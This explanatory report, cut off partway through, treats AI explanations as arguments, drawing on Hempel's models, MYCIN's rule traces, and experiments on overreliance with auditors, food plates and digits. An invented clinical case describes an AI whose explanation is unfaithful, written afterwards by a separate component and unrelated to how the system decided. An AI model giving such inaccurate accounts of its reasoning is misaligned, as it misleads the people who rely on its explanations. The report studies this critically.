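# What makes an AI system's explanation acceptable to a human: understandability, argument form and the power to reject it

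## What it means to treat an explanation as an argument

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make the outputs of computer systems intelligible to people. An output can be a diagnosis, a loan decision, a photo label or a move in a game. In this report, an *explanation* consists of reasons offered to a particular person for one of those outputs. Researchers took up the problem in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. Interest faded, then returned with machine learning, because a model that learns its own patterns from many examples seldom contains anything a person would recognise as a reason.

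In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that much of the newer work had a weak foundation, because most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Philosophers of science have had a more definite proposal for decades, that an explanation is an argument with premises, a conclusion, and a step from the premises to the conclusion. If this is right, a person who receives an explanation from an AI system can examine it like any other argument, by asking whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. If either answer is no, the person has grounds for rejecting the explanation.

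### A working definition

An explanation works as an argument for a person when three conditions hold:

1. The person can follow the reasons and the step from them to the output. This is *understandability*.
2. The reasons support the output. The support may be *deductive*, so that the output must be right if the reasons are true, or *inductive*, so that the reasons make the output probable and new information can overturn it.
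3. The person can accept the explanation or reject it, and a rejection has some effect on what happens next. This is the *power to reject*.

This definition combines ideas from several sources, and none of the authors discussed below states it in full. Definitions in XAI have understandability in common, and the demand for support comes from the philosophy of science. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, anticipated the power to reject when he demanded that people be able to refute a machine's decisions.

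The power to reject an explanation describes the recipient's circumstances, not the explanation itself, but it is worth keeping as a condition because of what arguing involves. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, separate three meanings of "argument": a reason, a unit made up of reasons and a claim, and a social activity in which people exchange reasons to convince a reasonable critic. Deductive and inductive support are features of the unit. The power to reject belongs to the activity, because someone who may not reject a claim cannot act as its critic.

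*Acceptance* here means the person's judgment that the explanation supports the output. (The word has a separate technical sense in formal argumentation theory, where an argument is acceptable if it has a defence against every counterargument in a given set, whoever happens to read it.)

### Hempel's two models

The most influential case for treating explanations as arguments comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, a book of 1965. Hempel described two main models. In a deductive-nomological explanation ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), one deduces the event from particular facts together with at least one general law. In an inductive-statistical explanation a statistical law takes the place of the general one, and the premises make the event highly probable without guaranteeing it. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, set two of Hempel's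 own examples side by side, and they fit the two schemas like this:

| | Deductive-nomological | Inductive-statistical |
|---|---|---|
| Particular facts | $C_1, \dots, C_k$: this crystal is a sodium salt and sits in a Bunsen flame | $S_j, P_j$: John Jones has a streptococcal infection and receives penicillin |
| Law | $L_1, \dots, L_r$: all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow | $p(R \mid S, P)$ is close to 1: almost all such infections clear up after penicillin |
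| Step | The conclusion follows necessarily | The premises make the conclusion very probable |
| Conclusion | $E$: the flame turns yellow | $R_j$: Jones recovers |

Both columns rest on the same idea about understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the premises show that the event was to be expected, either with certainty or with high probability.

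Hempel also required that the deduction fail without the law. "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded" implies that the bubbles first expanded, but it doesn't explain why they did. The generalisation must also be more than accidentally true. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure explains why a particular gas expanded when heated, but if all the members of a school board happen to be bald, that doesn't explain why Harry Smith, who sits on the board, is bald. Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory general account of the difference between laws and accidental generalisations. The difference matters for machine learning because a model trained on past cases may pick up accidental regularities as readily as lawful ones.

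Hempel attached the probability to the step from premises to conclusion. He considered "Jones will very likely recover" an incomplete sentence, because a recovery is likely or unlikely only relative to some body of evidence. In his simplest example, an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, and these premises give a white draw a probability of .999. Hempel thought the probability must be fairly close to 1 for the argument to explain anything, but he declined to name a minimum.

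### What a resistant strain does to each argument

John Jones has a severe streptococcal infection, receives penicillin and recovers. Hempel says only that the probability of recovery is "close to 1", so suppose that 950 out of 1,000 such patients recover after receiving penicillin. The explanation is then that Jones had the infection and received the drug, and 95 per cent of such patients recover, so, with probability 0.95, Jones recovers.

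Now the laboratory reports that Jones's strain is resistant to penicillin. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 patients carried a resistant strain and that 2 of those 40 recovered. This gives a rival argument of the same form: Jones had a resistant infection and received the drug; 95 per cent of such patients fail to recover; so, with probability 0.95, Jones does not recover. The two conclusions contradict each other, even though every premise in both arguments is true. The overall recovery rate is still 950 in 1,000 (948 of the 960 patients with ordinary strains, plus 2 of the 40), and Jones is still one of the thousand.

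Hempel called this the ambiguity of statistical explanation. In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, Hempel (1968) gave another example, in which Jones carries malaria parasites, which makes malaria probable at .9, and one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which makes its absence probable at .95. His remedy, the requirement of maximal specificity, is roughly that one must use the probability for the narrowest class the case is known to belong to, unless the extra detail makes no difference to the probability. The earlier Jones is known to have a resistant infection, so the 5 per cent recovery rate replaces the 95 per cent one.

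The rule has a drawback, which Hempel acknowledged. Whether an inductive explanation of a single event is acceptable now depends on what is known at the time. The first argument was acceptable before the laboratory report came in.

In a deductive version of the argument, the premises are that all streptococcal infections clear up after penicillin and that Jones had such an infection and received penicillin. The conclusion is that Jones recovers. Learning that the strain is resistant to penicillin leaves the inference valid but casts doubt on the first premise. If resistant infections do not clear up, that premise was false even when everybody believed it. No discovery can overturn a valid deduction whose premises are true. But medicine has few laws without exceptions, so the deductive form may help very little there, because it only moves the uncertainty from the inference to the law.

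Whether an explanation is deductive or inductive affects how a person can refute it. A *refutation* is a stated reason why an explanation is wrong or incomplete. To refute a deductive explanation, a person must find a false premise or a faulty step. They can refute an inductive explanation in the same ways, or by accepting every premise and pointing out a missing fact. For example, a physician who has read a laboratory report that the AI system cannot access can point out what the explanation is missing without knowing anything about how the system works.

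### The flagpole and the pill

A valid argument with true premises and a genuine law can still fail to explain its conclusion, because validity does not determine which facts explain which. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) discusses two standard counterexamples, one of which involves a flagpole and its shadow. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow on level ground must measure $10 / \tan 30° \approx 17.3$ metres, and this argument explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the same sun, since $17.3 \times \tan 30° \approx 10$ metres. This second argument is equally valid, but it does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Presumably somebody ordered a pole of that height.

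The other counterexample, from Salmon, features another John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. Men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. Everything in the argument is true, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't become pregnant. Hempel's conditions ensure that an explanation includes enough premises to reach the conclusion, but they don't exclude irrelevant ones.

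Philosophers responded to such cases differently. Salmon held that an explanation has to cite part of the event's causal history, so the pole can explain the shadow but not the reverse, and the pills are irrelevant. Philip Kitcher kept the view that explanations are arguments, but held that the best ones derive the most phenomena from the fewest patterns and premises. An unnecessary premise therefore counts against an argument, and deriving poles from shadows is worse than deriving shadows from poles because its patterns cover fewer phenomena. Valentino and Freitas, who also examined collections of everyday scientific explanations in natural language, partly agree with both. They find that explanations cite causes and mechanisms and also fit the event into a wider regularity, and they conclude that deductive or inductive form alone does not characterise explanations.

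The flagpole objection applies differently to AI systems. Suppose a program estimates heights from photographs and outputs "10 metres" for a pole. The length of the pole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, but it may be an excellent explanation of the *output*, because the program used the shadow to calculate the figure. It also gives the user a decent reason to believe the figure. Whether the asymmetry objection has any force therefore depends on whether the user wanted an explanation of the pole's height or of the program's estimate. The pill objection, which concerns irrelevant premises, still applies when the user wants the output explained. If an applicant's income alone settled a loan decision, an explanation that lists her shoe size beside her income misleads her about both the decision and her prospects.

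### Arguing that something is so and explaining why it is so

Hempel had already noticed that people ask "why?" for two purposes. Someone who asks why the television apparatus on a spacecraft failed accepts that it failed and wants to know the cause. Someone who asks why after hearing that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic wants evidence that it will.

Hahn and Tešić distinguish arguments, which people typically make for claims that are still in doubt, from explanations, which people can give for things everyone already knows. In their example, something has nibbled the cheese in a kitchen. A mouse would explain the nibbled cheese, but it isn't an argument that the cheese is nibbled, because anyone can see that it is. The nibbled cheese is, however, an argument that there is a mouse.

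The inference from cheese to mouse is *abductive*, meaning that one accepts a hypothesis because it best explains what one observes. Miller describes two versions. In the older and more cautious one, from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, someone observes a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, so there is reason to *suspect* that the hypothesis is true. In Josephson and Josephson's bolder version, the hypothesis explains the data and no other hypothesis explains them as well, so it is *probably true*. The added premise about rival hypotheses supports this stronger conclusion, but it is also where such arguments tend to fail, because it covers only the rivals that somebody thought of. For example, a child with a cheese knife might explain the evidence as well as a mouse would. Medical diagnosis often uses abductive reasoning. Under the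 working definition, abductive support is a kind of inductive support because true premises do not guarantee the conclusion.

The user of an AI system usually seems to need an argument rather than an explanation. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen does not yet know whether the patient has it, so she first needs a reason to believe or disbelieve it. There are exceptions. A person whose loan application has failed already knows the outcome and wants to know why, though she will probably go on to ask whether the refusal was right. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know what produced an output, especially when the output is wrong.

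Hempel thought that a good explanation of an event is always also a potential reason to believe that the event occurred. But explaining an AI system's output does not by itself give the user an argument that the output is correct. An account of how a program arrived at "pneumonia" is a reason to believe that the program produced that word, which the user already knows. It is a reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia only if the program's way of arriving at diagnoses is reliable.

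People readily treat explanations as arguments. Hahn and Tešić cite findings that explaining a claim raises confidence in it, and that people use explanations to support claims when evidence is thin. They want experiments on explainable AI to measure responses against a standard of what *should* convince a rational person, because recording what does convince people cannot show whether their trust is well placed. Labelling the parts of an argument is not enough to provide this standard. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme of claims, reasons and warrants, for instance, gives them no way to tell a good reason from a bad one.

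### Explanations for a particular person

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, start from the person who asks for an explanation, whom Hempel's schemas leave out. If someone asks why a car is red, "It reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres" is a fine answer in a physics class. Friends who know that the owner dislikes red want to hear that the dealer had no other colour. Both answers are true reasons, but which one explains depends on what the asker knows and why they are asking. Besold and Uckelman set three tests for a practical explanation. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, it must enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and it must at least approximate the truth. "The algorithm returned a no" is a reason why the bank refused a loan, but it doesn't tell the applicant how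 the refusal came about.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, goes further. It treats explanation as an interaction among the material offered, the recipient's knowledge, beliefs and goals, and the demands of the situation, rather than as a property of a text or diagram. On this view, material that doesn't help a particular person is only a candidate explanation for that person.

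Software engineers have moved in the same direction. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four earlier definitions in *In Terms of Explainability*, a proposal for systems that explain their own behaviour. All four mention a recipient, either an addressee or a target group; two add a context and one a goal. Leue and colleagues combine these elements, defining an explanation as information that contributes to a representative's understanding of some matter, in a context and with a goal. The representative is someone with the background knowledge and processing capacity typical of a target group. The paper then tightens the definition by requiring the information to be *provably correct* and its contribution to understanding *measurable*.

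The papers disagree about whether an explanation must be true. Besold and Uckelman accept an approximation, and Mueller and colleagues allow that an inaccurate explanation sometimes serves a user better. Leue and colleagues consider explanations based on false information undesirable, for example when an ambulance driver asks a traffic system for a safe route through a junction he cannot see. Their requirement is a sensible standard for engineers but an awkward definition. If only correct and effective information counts as an explanation, nobody can ever receive a wrong one, and it becomes hard to say what a person rejects when she rejects an explanation. The definition of Mueller and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. This report therefore defines an explanation as reasons offered to someone, and asks separately whether that person understands them and whether they are any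 good.

None of these definitions requires that the recipient be able to reject the explanation. Besold and Uckelman come closest, because in their definition an explanation gives the hearer power to act, and they remark that people subject to automated decisions need to accept an unfavourable outcome as well as understand it. But an applicant can understand a refusal, and act sensibly on that understanding, without any means of contesting the decision.

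### When understanding, acceptance, compliance and faithfulness come apart

*Compliance* means going along with an output, whatever one thinks of the reasons. *Faithfulness* means that the explanation reports what actually produced the output. An invented case with Jones as the patient shows how much both can differ from understanding and acceptance.

An AI system recommends penicillin to Jones's physician. She reads that the throat swab shows streptococcus and that nearly all such infections clear up after penicillin. She understands the explanation but does not accept it, because she has also seen the laboratory report on the resistant strain and judges that the reasons do not support the recommendation for this patient. The clinic's software lets her depart from a recommendation only with a supervisor's signature, and no supervisor is on duty, so she complies and prescribes penicillin.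 Months later, engineers discover that the explanation was unfaithful, because the system had never read the swab result. It recommended penicillin to almost everyone who came in with a sore throat in winter, and a separate component wrote the explanation afterwards.

Someone who saw only the prescription records would call this *overreliance*, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong, but the physician's judgment was sound and she lacked the power to act on it. (*Underreliance* is the opposite error, refusing an output when it is right.) A colleague who prescribes whatever appears on the screen without ever reading the accompanying text would leave an identical record, and Mueller and colleagues call that behavior complacency. Without the laboratory report, the physician would have understood the explanation, accepted it and complied, with good reason given the evidence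 she had, but the explanation would have been just as unfaithful.

Faithfulness and support are independent. If a system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode and gives that as the reason, its explanation is faithful but may be a very poor argument. The text about the swab was a respectable inductive argument, at least for patients with ordinary strains, but it had nothing to do with what the system did. Besold and Uckelman point out that people are good at constructing such reasons for their own decisions after the fact, and that we do not generally count the results as adequate explanations. Leue and colleagues require correctness, meaning that explanations should follow from correct models of the system and its surroundings. This is close to faithfulness but not quite the same, because a statement can be true of a system without naming what produced a particular output.

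If the argument is good, an explanation's unfaithfulness may not matter much for a single decision. The physician can look at the swab herself and judge whether the reasons hold up, regardless of how the system reached its recommendation. But unfaithfulness matters a great deal for the next patient. Mueller and colleagues expect a successful explanation to let users predict what a system will do, including the cases it will get wrong. A physician who believes the explanation about the swab will expect a different recommendation when the swab is negative, but in January the system will still recommend penicillin.

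## Rule traces and justifications: MYCIN and an experiment with auditors

MYCIN was a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections. Researchers at Stanford University, including Edward Shortliffe, built it from several hundred if-then rules elicited from medical experts. It prompted physicians for information about the patient and the laboratory findings, inferred which bacteria might be responsible, and recommended drugs. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) notes that MYCIN is reputed to be the first expert system that could really explain its reasoning.

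That ability grew out of a debugging command Shortliffe had added, which displayed the rule the program was working on in LISP code. The project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, recounts how the group realised that showing the same rule in English would help a physician see why the program requested a piece of information. Randall Davis, another member of the project, later replaced the command with two, WHY and HOW.

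### One rule and the replies it produced

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation. After 14 other questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints an English version of its Rule 037, divided into what it has established and what it still needs:

- **Established:** the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, which means that it can grow with or without oxygen.
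- **Still open:** whether the patient caught the infection outside hospital.
- **Conclusion if so:** there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves one level up its chain of reasoning and prints the rule that uses the organism's family to identify it. She can type HOW to move down the chain. If she asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). If she asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

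A reply to WHY explains why the program is asking a question. A reply to HOW is an argument for a conclusion, and the physician can follow it back to her own entries, where she would find out if she had typed the wrong stain result. Both replies are faithful more or less by construction, because the program produces them by translating the rules it actually uses. The choice of drugs was an exception at first, because the programmers had written that part directly in LISP. MYCIN could not explain it in the same way until Clancey redesigned it.

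The .8 is a *certainty factor*, which Scott and colleagues define as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the premises were definitely true. Like Hempel's probability, it applies to the step from premises to conclusion, so the argument is inductive. Uncertain premises weakened the conclusion further, because MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the lowest certainty among its conditions. If "facultative" has a certainty of .8 and the other conditions are certain, Rule 037 supports the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

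These numbers are not probabilities. In one consultation MYCIN listed eight possible identities for a single organism, from *E. coli* at .74 and *Bacteroides* at .7 down to *Salmonella* at .02. The eight figures add up to 2.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) adds that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix probability with judgments about costs and benefits. A physician who understood every word of Rule 037 could therefore still misread ".8" as "eight patients in ten".

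### What physicians said they wanted

MYCIN's builders expected physicians to refuse advice that came without reasons. They recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that physicians had tended to reject decision aids that were slow, unreliable or awkward to use, and seemed to prefer a tool to an "all-knowing" machine that states its conclusions as dogma. The fourth of the builders' seven prerequisites for acceptance was that the program give enough information about its reasoning for the user to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Explanations also mattered legally and morally, because the physician is responsible for what happens to the patient.

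A 1973 paper by Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, greatly influenced the group. Gorry wanted a program to identify the facts and steps behind a conclusion so that an expert could *correct* them. This is a stronger demand than the fourth prerequisite. A physician who ignores MYCIN's advice rejects it for one patient but leaves the rule that produced it unchanged.

The Stanford group later surveyed 146 physicians, as Teach and Shortliffe report in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing in August 1980, and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians who had not registered (41 per cent of the 149 approached). The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, averaging 1.42, ahead of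 being portable and available at any time (1.14). Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25.

Teach and Shortliffe's data don't quite support their conclusion that physicians will reject a system that offers advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. The survey's only two statements about accuracy concerned perfection, and a physician who doesn't expect perfection may still care a great deal whether a system is right nine times in ten or six times in ten. The survey also recorded what physicians said they would want, without making them choose between an accurate system that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did. MYCIN explained its advice and still never entered routine clinical use, so explanation was at most one of several requirements.

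The survey recommends that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". An understandable justification helps a physician judge the advice, whether she then accepts or rejects it, but a persuasive one is an advantage only if the advice is good.

### What the rules leave out

While building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, Clancey was surprised by how little the existing explanations could help a student. One rule, for example, was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth.

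When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they followed, the physicians were often slow and tentative, or could not do it at all. But the justification matters in unusual cases because, as Clancey points out, an expert who can reason about it knows when to break the rule. Suppose that tetracycline is the only drug likely to stop a dangerous infection in a six-year-old. A physician can weigh the infection against the harm behind the rule, which normally forbids giving the drug to young children, only if they know that the harm is stained teeth.

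Toulmin's scheme for the parts of an argument has a name for what the tetracycline rule lacks. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he divided an argument into a claim, the data for it, a *warrant* that connects the data to the claim, and sometimes a *backing* that supports the warrant. TheorizeIt's *Argumentation theory*, a summary of his model, lists two more optional parts, a *qualifier*, which gives the level of confidence, and a *rebuttal*, which names the conditions under which the claim fails. MYCIN's Rule 543, on meningitis in patients who take steroids, fits the scheme like this:

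| Part of the argument | Rule 543 |
|---|---|
| Claim | *E. coli* may be causing this patient's meningitis |
| Data | The meningitis is bacterial, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient takes corticosteroids |
| Warrant | The rule itself, which connects these findings to *E. coli* and two other bacteria |
| Qualifier | .4 |
| Backing | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection (missing from MYCIN) |
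| Rebuttal | None; an exception can appear only as a further condition of the rule |

Later research on expert systems distinguished three kinds of explanation. A *trace* lists the steps the system took, which gives the user the data, the warrant and perhaps the qualifier. A *justification* adds the backing. A *strategy* explanation describes the system's overall plan, such as looking early for anything that widens the range of possible causes. It explains why the system considered steroids at all, but not why steroids make *E. coli* more likely, and it has no obvious place in Toulmin's scheme.

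MYCIN's replies to WHY and HOW were rule traces. Some questions about strategy had no good answer, because the program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. Lacave and Díez observe that it was also very difficult to get a coherent argument out of a long chain of rules.

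### Twenty auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared traces, justifications and strategy explanations in a laboratory experiment based on a model of argument. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the outputs of a simulated expert system that diagnosed problems in auditing tasks and offered all three kinds of explanation. The researchers measured how the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications were the most effective at changing the auditors' attitudes.

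The ranking of the three kinds of explanation makes sense, although twenty people is a small sample. Professionals probably already know many of the rules in their field, so a trace may do little to help them decide whether to believe the conclusion. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already accept. The explanation of the tetracycline rule can stop at black teeth, for example, because people don't ask why anybody would mind having them. Gregor and Benbasat reviewed a larger body of experiments in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and reached a similar view. They expect explanations with adequate justification in Toulmin's sense to be more persuasive and to lead to more trust, agreement and acceptance.

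All of these measure how far people move towards the system. Ye and Johnson found that auditors considered a conclusion more believable after a justification. Believability is close to what this report calls acceptance, and measuring it is better than recording only whether the auditors complied. But the result does not show whether the extra belief was warranted.

Clancey gives an example of a backing that satisfies people but is false. Medical students have long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the explanation, though the sign remains useful. A student who finds this explanation convincing would presumably also be convinced by an equally neat explanation for a wrong rule.

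Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion is also most likely to go unnoticed in those fields.

Greater acceptance is hard to interpret by itself, because it can raise or lower the number of correct choices. As an invented example, suppose that a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that auditors without explanations accept 60 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. Justifications raise both rates to 80 per cent. The auditors now make the correct choice, accepting right advice or refusing wrong advice, in 68 cases instead of 56. If the system is right in only 40 cases out of 100, the same rise in acceptance lowers the number of correct choices from 48 to 44. In both cases, the auditors are no better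 at telling right advice from wrong. To detect an improvement in that ability, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report separately how often people follow it, as the overreliance experiments in the next section do.

### Does an explanation make people more critical?

Hahn and Tešić cite findings that suggest explaining a claim makes people more confident in it, which psychologists call the *explanation effect*. Reasons may therefore make users less critical of a conclusion, even though they give users something to disagree with. A likely cause is that to follow an explanation, people suppose for the moment that the conclusion is true and think about what would make it so, instead of looking for reasons why it might be false.

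Experiments with expert systems fit this pattern, though they don't isolate the cause. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues gave a complex judgment task to 146 insolvency professionals, 64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff. They used a fully working system, whereas most earlier studies had used simulated ones. People were more likely to follow the system's recommendations when explanations were available. The experts used explanations given *after* the recommendation more than the novices did, and the more they used them, the more they followed the recommendation.

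Seniority, then, did not lead auditors to use the explanations to disagree with the system. The dose-response pattern is weaker evidence than the basic comparison, because participants chose which explanations to open, and those already inclined to agree may have read more for reassurance. The experts may also have read the explanations critically and found them sound, and adherence alone can't show whether they did this or were talked into agreeing.

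In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) reason that details about a specialist's methods may make auditors more comfortable with the work, or more critical of it and so less willing to rely on it. They propose that which effect occurs depends on whether the specialist is a human or a system.

Lacave and Díez write that without explanation, users could not reject a system's recommendation when it is wrong, and would be reluctant to accept its advice even when it is right. On their account, explanation should reduce both overreliance and underreliance. Arnold and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about underreliance, since explanations made people more willing to follow advice. Neither their results nor Ye and Johnson's show that explanations helped anyone reject wrong advice.

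A physician can refuse a recommendation without hearing any reasons for it, for example because it contradicts a laboratory report. An explanation can show her where to look for the fault. MYCIN's "You said so" can point her to an entry she mistyped, and the backing of the steroids rule can help her question the rule if she knows enough physiology. But she has to request these explanations, and Gregor and Benbasat find that people won't use explanations that take too much effort to get. They also find that people turn to explanations when something seems anomalous, which is the most promising moment for catching an error, but a wrong recommendation that looks normal won't prompt her to check.

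The people who built these systems mostly worried about the opposite problem, that physicians would reject good advice. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe list four functions of a good explanation. One is to let people examine the program's reasoning when errors arise, but they assign this to the period when the system is still being built. The other three are to assure users that the reasoning is logical, persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teach them what they don't know. An unexpected recommendation may be one the physician would have missed, but it may also be a mistake, in which case her surprise was a good reason to hesitate.

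## Food plates, digits and share prices: deductive against inductive explanations

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants had some wrong advice to reject.

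The researchers compared two types of explanation, which they called deductive and inductive. The deductive explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised as the plate's main nutrients. The inductive explanation showed photographs of four other plates that the AI classed as similar, all on the same side of the fat threshold.

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 102 for the analysis. Eighteen worked without the AI and answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, slightly worse than chance. Another 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations and scored 68 per cent. The remaining 65 saw recommendations with explanations, which were lists for half the plates and photographs for the other half, and scored 74 per cent. Anyone who followed the AI on every plate would have scored 75 per cent.

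| | List of ingredients ("deductive") | Similar plates ("inductive") |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness of the AI, out of 5 | 3.92 | 3.65 |

Each question had only two possible answers, and people followed wrong recommendations 52 per cent of the time when the explanation was a list and 37 per cent of the time when it showed similar plates. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation, so the comparison is based on roughly 200 judgments per type. But Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up.

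This difference barely shows in the overall scores. With an AI that is right on three plates out of four, the figures in the table give about 74 per cent correct with similar plates and 73 per cent with lists. If the same rates held for other AIs, similar plates would give the better overall score when the AI is less than about 83 per cent accurate, and lists would above that. The small advantage of lists when the AI is right may be due to chance, so the break-even point is only an illustration.

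### The explanation people preferred

Overall, 63 per cent of participants preferred the AI with lists, even though the lists left them worse at catching errors. 65 per cent trusted it more and 68 per cent found it more helpful, but participants reported understanding the recommendations equally well with both kinds of explanation. A designer who relied on a questionnaire would have chosen the lists. So might a designer who measured only how far an explanation moves people towards agreeing with the system, as Ye and Johnson did with their auditors.

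These preferences were not stable either. In a separate experiment with 183 people, Buçinca and colleagues showed participants the true fat content of each plate and the AI's explanation, and asked them to predict the AI's answer. Researchers often use prediction tasks like this as an easier substitute for real decisions. This time 58 per cent put more trust in the AI that showed similar plates, and 62 per cent said they would rather use it. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both types of explanation (64 per cent), but they rated the lists as slightly more demanding, at 2.94 out of 5 against 2.79 for the similar plates.

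Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so in that task they preferred the one that was easier to study. When they only had to judge the plate, they could skip the explanation and go along with the AI, and they may have done this more often with the lists. They may also have thought the AI that gave lists was more competent because its explanations looked like hard work.

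The prediction task offers some support for this. Participants judged the AI's wrong ingredients appropriate half the time and its wrong example plates appropriate 47 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. So when people had to attend to the explanations, pictures were no better than words at revealing a mistake. Pictures had an advantage only when people could choose whether to look.

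The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while judging plates. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand. Many said the similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet participants agreed more with wrong recommendations when shown them. Some didn't notice that the plate in question differed from the other four, and others thought it was close enough. A sample of 11 is too small to outweigh the result from 65 people, but a much larger later study found the same thing with handwritten digits.

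### Digits and reviews

In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 others to say whether an online review was good, average or bad. Each person judged one item, with advice from a neural network. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw an inductive, abductive or deductive one. The digit network was about 99 per cent accurate in ordinary testing, but the researchers chose items so that the advice was wrong half the time.

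For digits, the inductive explanation showed the three most similar digits from the network's training examples. When the network was confident, the odds that a person agreed with it were almost four times as high with these examples as with no explanation or with the deductive explanation, a short caption describing the digit's shape. (If half of the people would have agreed without an explanation, about 79 per cent would agree after seeing the examples.) When the network was confident and wrong, the examples cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of what they were without an explanation.

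Cau and colleagues conclude that inductive explanations were the most persuasive in both tasks, even when the AI was wrong, but their detailed results are less uniform. When the digit network was uncertain, the abductive explanation, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, had a larger estimated effect on agreement than the inductive examples, though the difference was not significant. With reviews, examples made no significant difference when the network was confident, and raised agreement by almost exactly as much as the deductive explanation when it was uncertain. The clear contrast between inductive and deductive explanations therefore comes from the digit task when the network was confident.

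Even that contrast may be due to the particular drawings used. Each type of explanation had its own set of eight digits, and the network was both confident and wrong on only two in each set. The two drawings shown with examples may have been more misleading than the two shown with captions. Having hundreds of participants doesn't rule this out, because they all saw the same few drawings.

If both findings are real, though, examples helped people reject wrong advice about food but led them to follow wrong advice about digits. We can work through one case of each.

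### One plate and one digit

In one of the food items, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Suppose that the question is whether the plate is at least 30 per cent fat, and that the AI answers yes. Written out as an argument, the list of ingredients becomes:

1. The main ingredients on this plate are avocado and bacon.
2. Any plate with these main ingredients is at least 30 per cent fat.
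3. So this plate is at least 30 per cent fat.

With similar plates, the argument is:

1. This plate is like these four plates of avocado and bacon.
2. All four are at least 30 per cent fat.
3. So this plate is probably at least 30 per cent fat.

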